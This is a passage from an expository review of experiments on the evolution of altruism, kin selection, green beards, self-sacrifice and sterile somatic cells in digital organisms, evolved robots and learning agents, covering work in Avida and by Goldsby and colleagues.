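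When the kin instruction was unavailable, programs ran the random-giving instruction even less often than the neutral one. Selection opposed giving to random neighbours even though the recipient gained ten times what the donor lost and offspring were born close to their parents. Clune and colleagues remark that one might have expected otherwise. Selection may have opposed giving because of crowding among neighbours, as in Taylor's model. The result was similar in Vostinar's populations when every neighbour counted as kin.

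The second experiment added an instruction to give to any neighbour whose genome differed by fewer than 15 changes, whether or not it was a parent or offspring. Programs ended up running this instruction about 90 times each and the kin instruction fewer than 10 times. In MSUToday's *New MSU research sheds light on how we become altruistic*, Pennock said that populations already helping kin would evolve to help similar organisms instead. The published trials differed slightly, because they started with programs that did not yet help anyone and had both instructions available from the start.

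Giving by similarity won because similarity was a better guide to shared genes than kinship was. In the first experiment, about 35% of gifts to parents and offspring went to programs that differed from the donor by more than 15 changes. The average difference between donor and recipient was 14.4 changes when programs gave to kin and 7.5 when they gave by similarity. After two genomes have exchanged sections, a parent may not carry the same instruction for giving as its offspring.

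The advantage of similarity depended on how varied the population was. It remained when Clune and colleagues loosened the limit to as many as about 50 changes. At much lower mutation rates, similarity competed less well against kinship because all the programs were more alike, so a close match was weaker evidence that they shared a particular gene.

### Why the simple green beard failed

A green-beard gene should be more accurate still, since it helps only its other carriers. Clune and colleagues added an instruction that gave only to neighbours that had the same instruction and had run it at least once. Giving by similarity again beat every alternative, though they had expected the green-beard instruction to win. The final genomes contained no more copies of it than of the neutral instruction.

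The problem was that a program qualified for unlimited help by giving once. If every program gives twice and receives twice, each loses 10 units and gains 100. A mutant that gives only once loses 5 and still gains 100, so it is 5 units ahead. Selection continues to favour giving less until every program gives about once. The marker correctly identified programs that gave, but did not distinguish those that gave a lot from those that gave the minimum.

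To test this explanation, Clune and colleagues set the number of gifts a program had to make to qualify at 1, 25, 50 or 100. In each case, the number of gifts programs made rose to the requirement, or slightly above it, and stopped there. At a requirement of 100, which was also the most a program could give, the green beard finally outperformed both kinship and similarity.

The green beard's success in that case depended on the experimenters having chosen the right number. Kinship and similarity needed no such setting, because close relatives and similar programs tend to give similar amounts. A family that happened to give more could also diverge from its less helpful relatives, as in the earlier thought experiment. Clune and colleagues suggest that, for this reason, helping by kinship may be common in nature and green beards rare, although a green beard is in principle more accurate.

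They then tried a marker that changed with the amount of giving. Under this rule, which they called identical beard colour, a program gave only to neighbours that gave exactly as many times as it did. A mutant that gave less had a different "colour" and lost the help of programs that gave more. This rule beat those based on kinship and similarity, and giving stayed close to the maximum for thousands of generations.

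Donors and recipients under this rule differed by an average of 52.8 changes in genomes 100 instructions long, so the help was reaching programs that resembled the donor mainly in how much they gave. The rule also won when Avida placed offspring at random across the grid, which keeps families from staying together. Unlike the exploding programs, it therefore did not depend on relatives living close to each other.

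The final genomes contained an average of 3.6 copies of this instruction and 3.0 of the neutral one, which was not a significant difference. However, the programs had evolved to run the copies they had many more times. The number of copies of a gene in Avida may therefore not show how strongly selection has favoured its use.

Clune and colleagues think that living organisms are unlikely to use identical beard colours, because each mutation would have to change the amount of help, the marker and the response to the marker together. They found that several green-beard genes with different markers, each adding a fixed amount of help, could have the same effect. An ordinary green beard can also work for all-or-nothing acts.

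Self-destruction was a matter of degree in these experiments, although it may seem all-or-nothing. If an instruction has a 5% chance of killing the program each time it runs, running it once carries about half the risk of running it twice. If a marker showed only that a program carried the instruction, selection could presumably reduce the number of times programs ran it, just as it reduced the number of gifts.

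### What the experimenters supplied

The experimenters wrote the death instruction, so a program could acquire a working means of suicide through a single copying error instead of evolving it from simpler parts. The giving instructions were just as easy to acquire. In the experiments by Clune and colleagues, each birth brought an average of 0.75 mutations, and the language had about 30 instructions, so any particular instruction would newly appear in roughly one birth in 40. A living cell's machinery for destroying itself is unlikely to arise in one step, and these experiments do not show how long it might take.

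Avida also handled kin recognition for the programs. When a death instruction worked, the software compared the dying program's whole genome with each neighbour's, without error and without any burden on the program. Vostinar and colleagues describe this as idealised recognition, comparable to detecting a particular protein on a cell's surface. Real organisms can misread such signals, and other organisms can imitate them.

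The green beards had even stronger protection from imitation. Clune and colleagues' software ran each newborn program in a separate test environment to see whether it gave before placing it in the population. A program could give less than others, but it could not be a complete "falsebeard", displaying the marker while giving nothing.

In *Altruism via Kin-Selection Strategies That Rely on Arbitrary Tags* (Axelrod, Hammond and Grafen, 2004), the markers are arbitrary tags that evolve together with the strategies that use them. A later dissertation, *Models of Altruism by Phenotypic Similarity*, examines individuals that judge similarity from complex visible traits instead of reading each other's genomes. In its models, strategies that adjust to the surrounding population keep their advantage even when they use information from very few partners.

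Vostinar and colleagues chose a fivefold benefit, which they call extreme, to represent cases such as a toxin that kills competitors or a death that destroys a virus threatening the colony. They compared it only with no effect, so the experiment does not show how small a benefit would have been enough. They had also removed the programs' other ways of gaining speed. If the programs could improve in many other ways, selection for dying might be weaker relative to selection for other traits.

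None of this weakens the comparison with the controls, since only the benefit differed. Within these rules, the programs evolved how often they ran the instructions and, in the experiment with sensing, under what conditions. Johnson and colleagues gave the programs the ability to detect relatives but did not program them to hold back among relatives. Mutation and selection combined the two instructions and set the threshold at 92%.

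## Helping among evolved robots and neural-network foragers

In Avida, a single copying error could give a program a complete instruction for dying or for giving energy away. Researchers have also evolved robots and simulated foragers controlled by neural networks, in which weighted connections turn sensor readings into actions. A mutation in one connection may change how a robot steers, how well it finds food and whether it shares it. Selection for helping then acts on genes that also affect several other abilities.

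### Hamilton's rule in simulated robots

Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, examined whether the rule still made correct predictions under these conditions. They simulated groups of eight small wheeled robots, each group in an arena 50 cm square with eight food items. A robot collected an item by pushing it to the arena's one white wall. One output of its neural network then determined whether it kept or shared the item. It received c points for keeping the item and none for sharing it, in which case the other seven robots received b/7 points each.

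The network had 33 connections, and 33 genes set their strengths. Each population had 200 groups, or 1,600 robots. A robot's chance of passing on its genome was proportional to its points, and the researchers drew the next generation's groups from the whole population. They repeated this for 500 generations in simulation, which would have been impossible with real robots. In their earlier work, genomes that evolved in simulation had produced similar behaviour in real robots.

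To set relatedness, Waibel and colleagues filled the groups with different numbers of clones:

| Copies of each genome in a group of eight | Relatedness (r) |
|---|---|
| Eight different genomes | 0 |
| 3, 3 and 2 | 0.25 |
| 6, 1 and 1 | 0.54 |
| 7 and 1 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 1 |

In a group of eight robots, six of which share a genome, the probability that two randomly chosen robots are both among the six is 6/8 × 5/7, or about 0.54. The different genomes within a group came from random members of the previous generation, so they were unrelated.

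The experiment combined these five levels of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit, with 20 populations for each of the 25 combinations. The robots behaved randomly at first and shared about half the items they collected. By the end, they shared most of their food where r was greater than c/b and very little where r was smaller. When r equalled c/b, sharing stayed at about half on average, but some populations drifted towards sharing and others towards keeping, as the rule predicts for an act that only breaks even. A standardised measure of the variation between populations was 0.204 in these cases and below 0.02 in the others.

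Waibel and colleagues call a robot's score its inclusive fitness, but the score consisted of the food the robot kept and its share of what others gave, with no credit for helping relatives. The scoring therefore did not build in this result. Theory did not guarantee it either, because simple derivations of the rule assume that mutations have small effects that do not depend on other genes. The researchers tested single mutations in 4,000 evolved robots under each of two conditions, and over 40% of the mutations changed foraging performance by more than a quarter. In nearly 60% of cases, a mutation's effect depended on a change in another gene.

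The simulation still included the simplifying assumption that the effects of sharing added up. A shared item was worth b points however much the others shared, so the extra term in van Veelen's version of the rule was zero. Outside the simulation, the value of help often depends on what others do, which makes b and c hard to measure. Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, describe an experiment with this kind of dependence, in which at least two robots had to push a large token together to earn a point for everyone in a group of ten. A single robot could push a small token and earn one point for itself. Unrelated robots always specialised in small tokens, and altruism evolved only where groups contained relatives.

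Random mixing also simplified the test of Hamilton's rule. The robots started in random positions, looked identical and had no memory, so they could not favour their own clones. Each new generation drew on the whole population, so the robots did not compete mainly with the relatives they had helped, unlike the females on Taylor's patches. The experiment is good evidence that the rule can hold despite complicated genetics, but it does not show how well the rule would predict altruism where relatives compete for space or where b and c keep changing.

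A robot that shared lowered its own chance of reproducing, but it could not sacrifice its life because every robot ran for the same ten 60-second trials. Self-preservation could not evolve either, since nothing threatened the robots.

### Robots that can run out of power

In another experiment that Floreano and Keller describe, each robot had a simulated battery that would run out after 50 cycles of sensing and moving, a third of the way through a trial, unless the robot recharged it by driving over a black patch in one corner. The score rewarded fast movement away from the walls, so a robot scored very little on the patch and nothing directly for recharging.

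After 200 generations, the best robots explored most of the arena, returned to the patch when about 10% of their charge remained, and stayed only long enough to turn around. Self-preservation evolved because a robot that ran out of charge could earn no more points. It evolved only as far as it raised the score, since a robot that maximised its own safety would have stayed on the patch.

In a third experiment, predator robots chased prey robots, and each prey was scored directly on survival, measured by how long it avoided capture. The prey evolved to flee at high speed, then to wait and back away, and later to spin on the spot so that a predator was less likely to approach from a side without sensors. No strategy lasted, because the predators were evolving too.

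### Parents that feed their young

In all these experiments, a researcher's formula determined which robots reproduced. Researchers can instead let agents reproduce whenever they have gathered enough energy. Survival then matters only because it lets an agent make copies of itself. In *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness*, Sharma (2026) found that evolution continued after she removed all scoring, but that the agents reached a firm limit in complexity. They passed it only after Sharma changed how their genomes encoded their structure.

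Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution*, tested whether parents in a population without scoring would evolve to feed their young. Their simulated world is a grid of 100 by 100 squares where plants sprout at random and up to 2,500 agents can live. Each agent starts with 65 units of energy. It loses 0.1 per time step and 1 more for each action, gains 20 from eating a plant, and dies if its energy falls below zero. With at least 85 units, it can spend 30 to produce one offspring, whose neural network is a copy of its own with small random changes. The offspring is an infant for 100 steps and cannot reproduce during that time. Agents do not learn during their lives.

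Each agent can see the plants and other agents in an 11 × 11 block around it. It can also tell which agents are infants and which are its own offspring. One of its seven actions transfers 20 units of energy to the agent directly in front of it. The rules don't reward this transfer, which uses two-thirds of the energy needed to produce another offspring.

The researchers made life harder for infants by reducing the energy they got from plants, the chance that their attempts to eat succeeded, or the chance that their attempts to move succeeded. Adults kept their full abilities, so a gift should have helped infants more without increasing the loss to parents. In control runs without the feeding action, the harsher settings generally reduced the number of infants that survived to adulthood. The main runs lasted 500,000 steps, with 20 runs for each setting.

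A parent might feed its own offspring often simply because they are nearby. Taylor-Davies and colleagues therefore measured the bias towards offspring as

share of gifts that went to the giver's offspring − share of face-to-face encounters that were with the agent's own offspring

If 60% of gifts went to offspring but only 40% of encounters were with them, the bias would be 0.2.

Agents gave more food, and favoured their offspring more, where being fed added more to an infant's lifespan. This benefit accounted for about 25% of the variation in feeding and 12% of the variation in bias towards offspring, both measured on a logarithmic scale. Feeding and bias were more closely linked to each other, with one accounting for 71% of the variation in the other. A weakness in the estimate of the benefit is that it compares the lifespans of fed and unfed infants, and infants that live longer have more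 opportunities to be fed.

When the researchers removed the ability to recognise offspring, the link between the benefit and feeding weakened, but it weakened considerably more when newborns appeared at random places instead of next to their parents. In these populations, living near relatives mattered more than recognising them. Taylor-Davies and colleagues take the relatedness r between parent and offspring to be close to 1 because the two have almost identical networks. But r also depends on how much the rest of the population differs from them, which the experiment did not measure.

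Whether this feeding is altruistic depends on how one counts reproductive success. A parent gives up energy that it could have used to survive or to have another offspring. But if only offspring that reach adulthood count, a parent that keeps its infant alive may have more of them. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the evolution of parental care than for sacrifice on behalf of other relatives. Self-preservation evolved alongside the feeding, at least to the extent that a lineage could last only if its members found and ate food.

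Sharing can also benefit the giver more directly. In *Tapes Together Strong* (2026), evolving programs stop receiving energy from their surroundings once they hold 128 units. A program above this limit can give some energy to a partner, take in more from its surroundings, and then get back the energy it gave.

### Robots that leave food behind

Robots can also evolve by passing genomes directly to each other. *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics* (2017) reviews such systems, in which nothing outside the robots oversees evolution. Montanier and Bredeche (2011), in *Surviving the Tragedy of Commons*, simulated 100 such robots. Each robot's active genome sets the weights of its neural network. As the robot moves around, it sends slightly mutated copies of this genome to nearby robots and stores the copies it receives. After 400 steps, it deletes its active genome and picks one of the stored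 genomes at random.

A genome is therefore erased from its robot at a set time, however well the robot has kept itself running, and lasts only through copies in other robots. A robot that runs out of energy early stops and loses its genome, so it spreads no more copies of it. Selection favours finding enough food to keep moving and meet other robots, and the number of active robots rose quickly as the populations evolved.

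Each food item held up to 50 units of energy, and a robot could take all or part of it. The item then grew back in a time proportional to the amount taken. Montanier and Bredeche measured altruism as the energy a robot had room to store but left behind. When a fully eaten item grew back in fewer than 100 steps, robots typically left almost nothing. With longer delays, they evolved to leave some food, although no formula rewarded them for leaving food.

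Restraint did not settle at the level that kept the most robots running. When the researchers moved populations from a delay of 400 steps to one of 200, restraint fell sharply at first and more robots stayed active. Restraint then rose again and the number of active robots declined. In another test, each robot sampled three stored genomes and chose the one most similar to its previous genome, which favoured kin. This roughly doubled restraint but reduced the number of active robots.

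In a later study, *Evolution of Altruism and Spatial Dispersion* (2013), Montanier and Bredeche fixed the amount of food robots left behind at 5 or 40 units in some populations and let it evolve in others. They then lengthened the regrowth delay until every population died out. Where restraint could evolve, robots left nothing while food was plentiful and about 5 units once it became scarce. Populations fixed at 5 units survived best at first, but those fixed at 40 did better as conditions worsened. Evolved restraint stayed near 5 units even when 40 would have kept more populations alive, although a few evolving populations lasted as long as any.

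Theory predicts that altruistic robots should stay closer to home, where their neighbours are more likely to be relatives. Montanier and Bredeche found instead that the more restrained robots roamed further while food was becoming scarcer. But when they tested the evolved robots under identical conditions, those from populations that left 40 units covered less ground than those from populations that left 5, as predicted. Food scarcity had apparently hidden this pattern.

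These robots gave up energy and ran a greater risk of stopping, but did not kill themselves. Their restraint may not have been entirely altruistic, because the robots that left 40 units tended to circle in one area and so could return to food they had spared. The measure counts what a robot gives up at the time, without subtracting what it gets back later.

### Selection on what agents find rewarding

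The neural networks described so far stayed fixed for life. In reinforcement learning, an agent's network changes with experience to increase a numerical reward, so evolution can act on what the agent finds rewarding. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) tried this with agents that collected apples in groups of five. In one game, apples grew only if some agents left the orchard to clean the water supply, which earned them no reward. In another, apples grew back only near remaining apples, so picking them too fast destroyed the supply.

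Each agent had a small additional network that generated an internal reward from the apples that the agent and the others had recently collected. When each agent had its own such network, selection favoured the networks that led their agents to collect more apples. With randomly chosen partners, evolving the networks this way did not help in the cleaning game, where groups ended up with almost no apples, and helped only moderately in the other game.

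Cooperation evolved when the researchers grouped cooperative agents together, which worked like a green beard that could not be faked. It also evolved with random partners when all five agents in a game used the same reward network and selection on these networks depended on the group's total harvest. Because the five agents shared their motives, none could gain by being more selfishly motivated than the rest, so selection on motives could act only between groups, as it does when every group starts from a single founder. The rest of each agent's network was still selected for the apples that agent collected itself.

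In the cleaning game, the successful reward networks rewarded an agent when other agents received rewards. An agent that cleaned gave up apples, which lowered its chance of being copied. It did not risk its life, because every agent played all 1,000 steps of each game. As with the robots that shared food, self-preservation had no opportunity to evolve.

### Rewards that count relatives

Instead of evolving a reward, researchers can write one that already counts relatives. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, used k for the share of genes that two agents have in common and gave each agent, at every step of its life,

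reward = sum of k over all living agents, including itself

When an agent died, it received a final reward for the relatives expected to live after it, with later steps counting for less.

In their simpler world, five families competed for food on a grid. Members of a family were genetically identical and used the same neural network. Agents ate one unit of food per step, could reproduce between the ages of 5 and 40, and died of old age at about 50. Two attacks killed an agent, and the killer took half of the victim's food.

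The agents first learned to find food and to attack every agent they met. When they later began to reproduce, they came into contact with more relatives and killed more of them. Once they learned to recognise kin, this killing declined and average lifespan peaked. Finally, old agents that could no longer reproduce began to let younger relatives kill and eat them. The population grew, while average lifespan fell.

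For example, an agent aged 42 has about eight steps left to live. If it holds 20 units of food, its killer gets 10, which is what a parent gives to a newborn. The family loses at most about eight steps of one member's life, and the food may help to produce a new member that lives for 50 steps. To test whether the killing helped, Abrantes and colleagues blocked all attacks within one family, and that family became smaller. Before the final stage, blocking attacks made the family larger.

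These agents gave up their lives only in old age, when they could no longer reproduce and their residual reproductive value was zero. Self-preservation appeared first and then disappeared at that age. This matches what Hamilton's rule predicts for animals that have finished breeding. But the designers wrote a reward that counted relatives, even after the agent's death. The experiment shows that learning can discover self-sacrifice when such a reward makes it worthwhile, but not whether natural selection would produce the reward. The main runs used a version of the reward that counted the food relatives collected, in order to speed up learning. With the standard reward, the same four stages appeared less regularly.

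Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, doubt that these results clearly demonstrate new social behaviour beyond competition between teams. In their own experiment, 64 learners each had a different combination of six genes, each with two variants. They played games in which cooperating lowered a learner's payoff by c and raised its partner's by b. Each learner's reward was its own payoff plus its partner's payoff multiplied by h, the fraction of genes they shared. The learners came to cooperate when h was greater than c/b, a condition Rosseau and colleagues compare to Hamilton's rule.

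The match follows almost directly from the reward, since cooperating changes it by hb − c. But h is not the same as r. Two learners picked at random share about half their genes (h ≈ 0.5), so a learner would help an average stranger whenever c/b was below about 0.5. Selection would not favour that help for any positive c, because r between random members of a population is zero.

Engineers have also adapted Hamilton's rule to decide when machines should help each other, as in *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025). For robots exploring dangerous places, *Cooperative Risk-Aware Exploration in Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems Using Algorithmic Altruism* (2026) notes that "relatedness" can stand for the importance of another robot's task. These systems are designed to be altruistic, so they are not evidence that altruism would evolve.

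How far a reward that counts relatives encourages self-preservation depends on exactly what it counts. Rosseau and colleagues propose three versions for future experiments in which agents will have to survive and reproduce. Suppose that one of two genetically identical agents dies:

| Reward | What it counts at each step | What the surviving copy loses |
|---|---|---|
| Longevity | Each distinct genotype still alive | Nothing |
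| Replication | Births minus deaths | 1, once |
| Combined | Every living agent | 1 for each step the other would have lived |

All three rewards weight the count by genetic similarity. Under the longevity reward, an agent's death matters only if it is the last copy of its genotype or if its death makes the remaining copies more likely to die. The combined reward, which is essentially the one Abrantes and colleagues used, gives some value to every extra step an agent lives, but a death can still increase the total reward if it lets enough relatives live longer or reproduce.

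## Sterile working cells in digital multicellular organisms

Most of the robots and foragers gave up some food or energy but could still reproduce. Most cells in an animal's body, by contrast, cannot found a new animal. A skin cell may divide many times, but its descendants die with the body. Biologists call cells that can found a new organism germ cells, and cells that work for the organism but cannot found another one soma. Heather Goldsby and colleagues have studied how soma could evolve in groups of digital organisms that grow and reproduce as units.

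### Specialists that could not manage alone

Goldsby first studied how members of a group come to do different work. In *Task-switching costs promote the evolution of division of labor and shifts in individuality*, Goldsby, Dornhaus and colleagues (2012) evolved groups of programs that lost time whenever they changed tasks. The details come from Goldsby's dissertation (2011), *The Evolution of Division of Labor in Digital Organisms*.

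Each group grew from one program, and its members were genetically identical. They collected resources by performing nine logical operations, each with its own limited supply of resources. A program that performed an operation took up to 5% of what remained in that supply, so a group gained more from a variety of operations than from repeating one. A group that had collected 500 units of resources produced a new group, which replaced an existing one.

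The variety could come from generalists, which performed several operations in turn, or from specialists. Goldsby ran 50 populations in which switching operations took no extra processor cycles, 50 in which each switch took 25, and 50 in which it took 50. Goldsby measured specialisation by how much a program's identity revealed about the operation it was performing, with a score of zero if every program performed the same mix. The score averaged 0.49 with no extra cycles, 0.79 with 25 and 1.09 with 50. Groups performed five or six kinds of operation in all three cases, so the scores rose because individual programs had become more specialised.

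Programs with the same genome can specialise only by responding to differences in their circumstances. Most of these groups used messages to do this. When Goldsby disabled the message instructions in the best groups, the median score fell from 1.05 to zero, because many groups could no longer collect enough to reproduce in the time allowed. In another environment, which had 25 numbered roles, one group used position instead. Each program added its column number to five times its row number and took the role with that number.

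Programs also came to depend on each other. They performed complex operations by using the results of simpler ones that neighbours had solved and sent to them, according to a press release, *Division of labor offers insight into the evolution of multicellular life* (2012). Ofria said that programs tested in isolation "could no longer make copies of themselves". Goldsby and colleagues are more cautious in their abstract, stating that under high switching costs many programs could no longer perform tasks alone. A program that cannot copy itself alone gains no evolutionary advantage from surviving outside its group. *Ratcheting the evolution of multicellularity*, by Libby and Ratcliff, describes a similar "ratcheting" process in which cells acquire traits that entrench them in a group.

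In another experiment in the dissertation, a group could reproduce only after its members had performed each of two operations 250 times. One operation was safe, and the other had a 25% chance of killing the program before the work counted. Programs that survived the work died of old age after about 1,200 cycles. Even when the ancestor performed the risky operation first, its descendants evolved to perform it later, at an average age of 750 cycles, compared with 453 for the safe one.

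In one group that Goldsby analysed, each program performed the safe operation and reproduced, did both again, and then repeated the risky operation until it died. With a 25% risk, a program completes the operation three times on average before it dies, so a group would lose about 83 members to reach 250 completions. By the time a program began the risky work, it had produced two others and had less of its life left, so the group lost less when it died. When both operations were risky, many groups lost the ability to reproduce and persisted only because the other groups could not reproduce either, and so could not replace them.

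In both experiments, Avida stored a separate copy of each group's genome and used that copy to found new groups. Goldsby had therefore built in a separation between germ and soma. A program could multiply inside its group, but its mutations could not reach another group, so a cheater that arose by mutation could not spread beyond its own group. To test whether cells would evolve to give up founding new groups, the researchers first had to let them found groups.

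### The dirty-work experiment

The structures that supply cells with energy also produce reactive chemicals that can damage DNA. Michod and Bendich proposed that a body could protect its genes by leaving most of this "dirty work" to cells that will not found the next generation. Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues (2014) tested this proposal with digital multicellular organisms in *The Evolutionary Origin of Somatic Cells under the Dirty Work Hypothesis*.

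The digital world held 400 multicells, groups of digital cells that each grow from one founder and reproduce as a unit. Each multicell could have up to 25 cells on a 5 × 5 grid, and its cells again collected resources by performing nine logical operations. When a multicell had 500 units of resources, the software randomly chose one of its fertile cells, sometimes mutated it, and used it to found a new multicell that replaced another.

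Eight of the nine operations could damage the cell that performed them, because each time a cell performed one, every instruction in its genome had a small chance of changing into another. These changes could destroy the cell's ability to work or to copy itself, and if the cell later founded a new multicell, the whole multicell inherited them.

Mutation could also give a cell an instruction that made it sterile when executed. The cell could still work and divide, but neither it nor any of its descendants could found a new multicell. The ancestral multicells had no sterile cells and performed only the harmless operation.

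Goldsby and colleagues ran 30 populations at each of several damage levels. Without damage, sterile cells remained rare. They were most common when each damaging operation had a 0.00075 probability of changing each instruction. At that level, an average of 71.6% of cells were sterile, or about 18 in a full multicell of 25, and they did 99% of the damaging work. A sterile cell performed an average of 64.2 damaging operations, compared with 0.6 for a fertile cell. If the genome had 100 instructions, as in Goldsby's earlier experiments, a sterile cell would acquire about five mutations and a fertile cell almost none.

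Sterile cells were less common at damage levels ten and a hundred times higher. At those levels, damaging work ruined a genome so quickly that selection removed it before division of labour could begin. At very low levels, germ cells needed little protection. Goldsby and colleagues defined soma as sterile cells that do a disproportionate share of the damaging work. The few sterile cells at the lowest level above zero did less of this work than the fertile cells, so they did not count as soma.

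The result also depended on the cells needing the dangerous resources. When the researchers provided unlimited resources for the harmless operation, the multicells did not evolve to perform damaging work, and few sterile cells appeared.

### From unequal work to sterility

In a multicell with 25 fertile cells, each cell has a 1/25 (0.04) chance of founding the next multicell. If one cell becomes sterile, it loses this chance and the other 24 share it. The multicell still produces as many offspring as before. In Hamilton's rule, the sterile cell's loss (c) and the other cells' total gain (b) are both 0.04. When all the cells are genetically identical, their relatedness (r) is 1, so rb − c is zero. Selection therefore neither favours nor opposes sterility in itself, and sterility can spread by selection only if it leads to better founders.

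Sterile working cells could have evolved in two ways. If sterility came first, it would have had to spread by chance until the sterile cells took on the damaging work. If the work came first, the multicell would have collected resources faster immediately, but would have risked damaging the cells that would found new multicells.

Goldsby and colleagues traced the ancestry of the evolved multicells and found that, before sterility evolved, some fertile cells did much more of the damaging work than others. The researchers called these hard-working cells "pseudo-soma" because they behaved like soma but could still found new multicells. The other cells stayed largely undamaged. In all 30 populations, this unequal work came before the mutations that made the hard-working cells sterile. The average amount of damaging work done by fertile cells fell once sterile cells had become common.

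Suppose that 18 of a multicell's 25 cells do work that damages them. If all 25 are fertile, the next founder will be a damaged worker 72% of the time. If the 18 workers become sterile, the founder will always be one of the seven cells that didn't do this work. The multicell still collects resources just as quickly, so sterility has an immediate advantage.

As in the earlier groups, cells with the same genome behaved differently. In 29 of the 30 populations they responded to messages, and in 12 they used their position on the grid. Sterility therefore made use of signals that had already evolved to divide the work.

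To test whether the intermediate stage mattered, the researchers prevented fertile cells from protecting one another by working unequally. When a fertile cell performed a damaging operation, the software applied the damage to whichever fertile cell had received the least. On average, only 6.4% of cells became sterile, and the difference in damaging work between sterile and fertile cells was a tenth as large as before.

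This control supports the proposed evolutionary route well. It changed where the damage from fertile cells went, so a multicell whose sterile cells did all the damaging work should still have had undamaged founders. That division of labor would have been just as useful, but few populations could reach it without the intermediate step.

### Harder work and faster ageing

Goldsby and colleagues then made some operations much more harmful than others. The most harmful one changed each instruction with a probability of 0.006, eight times the earlier level. Soma evolved in 27 of 30 populations, and in 24 of those 27 the multicells evolved to perform the most harmful operation. When the researchers made sterility impossible, only 3 of 30 populations evolved to perform it, and they did so about 236 times on average, compared with 1,110 when sterility was possible. Sterile cells therefore allowed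 populations to use a resource that few could use without them.

The multicells aged as a result. Their ancestors did only harmless work and could have continued at the same rate indefinitely. After damaging work evolved, a multicell collected resources quickly when young and more slowly as its cells deteriorated. Late in life, multicells with soma collected resources at 18% of their early rate, compared with 40% for those that could not evolve soma.

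This matches the conventional explanation of ageing, in which traits that help early in life cause harm later. Unlike early death in Werfel's simulations, the old multicell's decline had no benefit and was only a side effect of faster reproduction. Its body wore out, but the genome it had protected passed undamaged to the offspring.

The experiment shows that a conflict between working and preserving genetic information is enough for soma to evolve, but other conditions could also favour it. For example, some algal cells cannot swim and divide at the same time because both need the same structures. Goldsby and colleagues suggest that the trade-off in their experiment may also apply within cells, since early life may have used RNA both to store information and to do chemical work before DNA took over the first function and proteins the second.

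Simple groups of cells often revert to living singly, but division of labour may also make multicellularity harder to lose. *Division of labor promotes the entrenchment of multicellularity* (Conlin, Goldsby and colleagues, 2023) reports this effect in digital multicells that faced the same trade-off between work and genetic damage.

### What happens to cells that regain fertility

Sterility creates an opportunity for cheaters. If a mutation disables the sterility instruction in a working cell, the cell can found new multicells again. For example, in a multicell with seven fertile cells and 18 sterile workers, a worker that regains fertility goes from no chance of founding the next multicell to a one-in-eight chance. The other cells still do their share of the work, so the cheater loses nothing by competing with the germ cells.

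Goldsby and colleagues introduced such cheaters, which they called defectors, into populations that had already evolved soma. They chose cells at random, disabled their sterility instruction and made them fertile, then let the populations evolve for another 2,000 updates. The defectors became more common at first, as expected from their advantage inside each multicell, but eventually died out.

The defectors failed because every cell in the multicells they founded inherited the disabled instruction, so none became sterile. If 18 of the 25 cells in such a multicell continue to do damaging work, only 28% of the possible founders are undamaged cells. The chance that three founders in a row come from these cells is 0.28³, or about 2%. In a multicell with sterile workers, every founder comes from the protected cells. The defectors' descendants therefore accumulate damage and collect resources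 more slowly, and other multicells replace them.

The defectors did well only for a time, like the long-lived consumers in Werfel's model. This result is especially useful because the defectors could not take over even though the researchers started with them in many multicells instead of waiting for rare mutations. Sterility might not survive under other conditions, since the defectors died out only because the work was damaging enough to harm their offspring.

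### Why a single founder matters

As in the earlier theory, starting each multicell from a single founder separates defectors from the cells they could exploit. Defectors might have lasted longer if each new multicell had started from ten cells, one of them a defector. The other nine would have produced sterile workers, and the defector's descendants could have benefited from their work and competed to be among the next founders.

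With one founder, the cells of a multicell can differ only through mutations that arise while it grows, which keeps their relatedness, r, close to 1. A founder also needs relatively few divisions to produce a body of 25 cells, which leaves little time for new cheaters to arise and multiply. Damaging work lowered r because the mutations it caused made the cells less alike. Sterility limited this effect by keeping damaged genomes out of the next generation.

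A founder's quality also matters more when it is the only founder. If one of ten founding cells was damaged, the other nine could still do well, but damage to a single founder affects the whole body. The bottleneck that exposes cheaters therefore probably also increases the benefit of protecting germ cells. *Multicellularity makes somatic differentiation evolutionarily stable*, a study of engineered yeast, makes the related argument that mutants that produce no soma cannot win if germ cells have preferential access to the benefits soma provides.

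### When individuals and groups want different things from selection

*The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* (2014) compared different numbers of founders, which the dirty-work experiment of the same year did not. In its groups, the work that earned an individual the most was not the best for the group. Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues evolved 400 groups of up to 25 organisms that could perform five logical operations, but each organism could earn a reward for only one. The two simplest operations doubled an organism's speed, two others tripled it, and the hardest quadrupled it, so selection within a group favoured the hardest.

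Selection between groups favoured variety. Every 100 updates, the software held 400 contests among five randomly chosen groups and copied the group that performed the most kinds of operation. The researchers compared populations with both pressures, only one of them, or neither:

| Selection on the organisms | Average kinds of operation per group, out of five |
|---|---|
| Neither pressure | 0.89 |
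| Within groups only | 0.77 |
| Between groups only | 4.46 |
| Both | 4.51 |

Selection between groups was thus strong enough to maintain the less rewarding work. But even the least rewarding operation doubled an organism's speed, so performing it was not much of a sacrifice compared with doing nothing. In a harsher version of the experiment, every operation slowed the organism performing it to between 25% and 75% of its normal speed. Groups under both pressures still performed 3.66 kinds of operation on average. This is closer to altruism in the evolutionary sense, because each organism would have reproduced faster by performing none.

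Holding contests less often weakened selection between groups only moderately. With 500 updates between contests instead of 100, groups still performed an average of 3.85 kinds of operation. Migration had a much larger effect. When 5% of newborns moved to another group, the average fell from 4.51 to 2.99, and at 20% it fell to 2.05. As in group selection theory, mixing made the groups more alike and exposed each one to organisms that had evolved elsewhere.

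In the main experiment, the software copied every member of a winning group. The researchers also tried founding each new group with a random sample:

| Organisms sampled to found a group | Average kinds of operation | Average differences between two genomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.02 | Not reported |
| 2 | 3.65 | Not reported |
| 3 | 4.24 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 4.43 | 0.30 |
| 15 | 4.57 | 9.61 |
| 25 | 4.51 | 15.30 |

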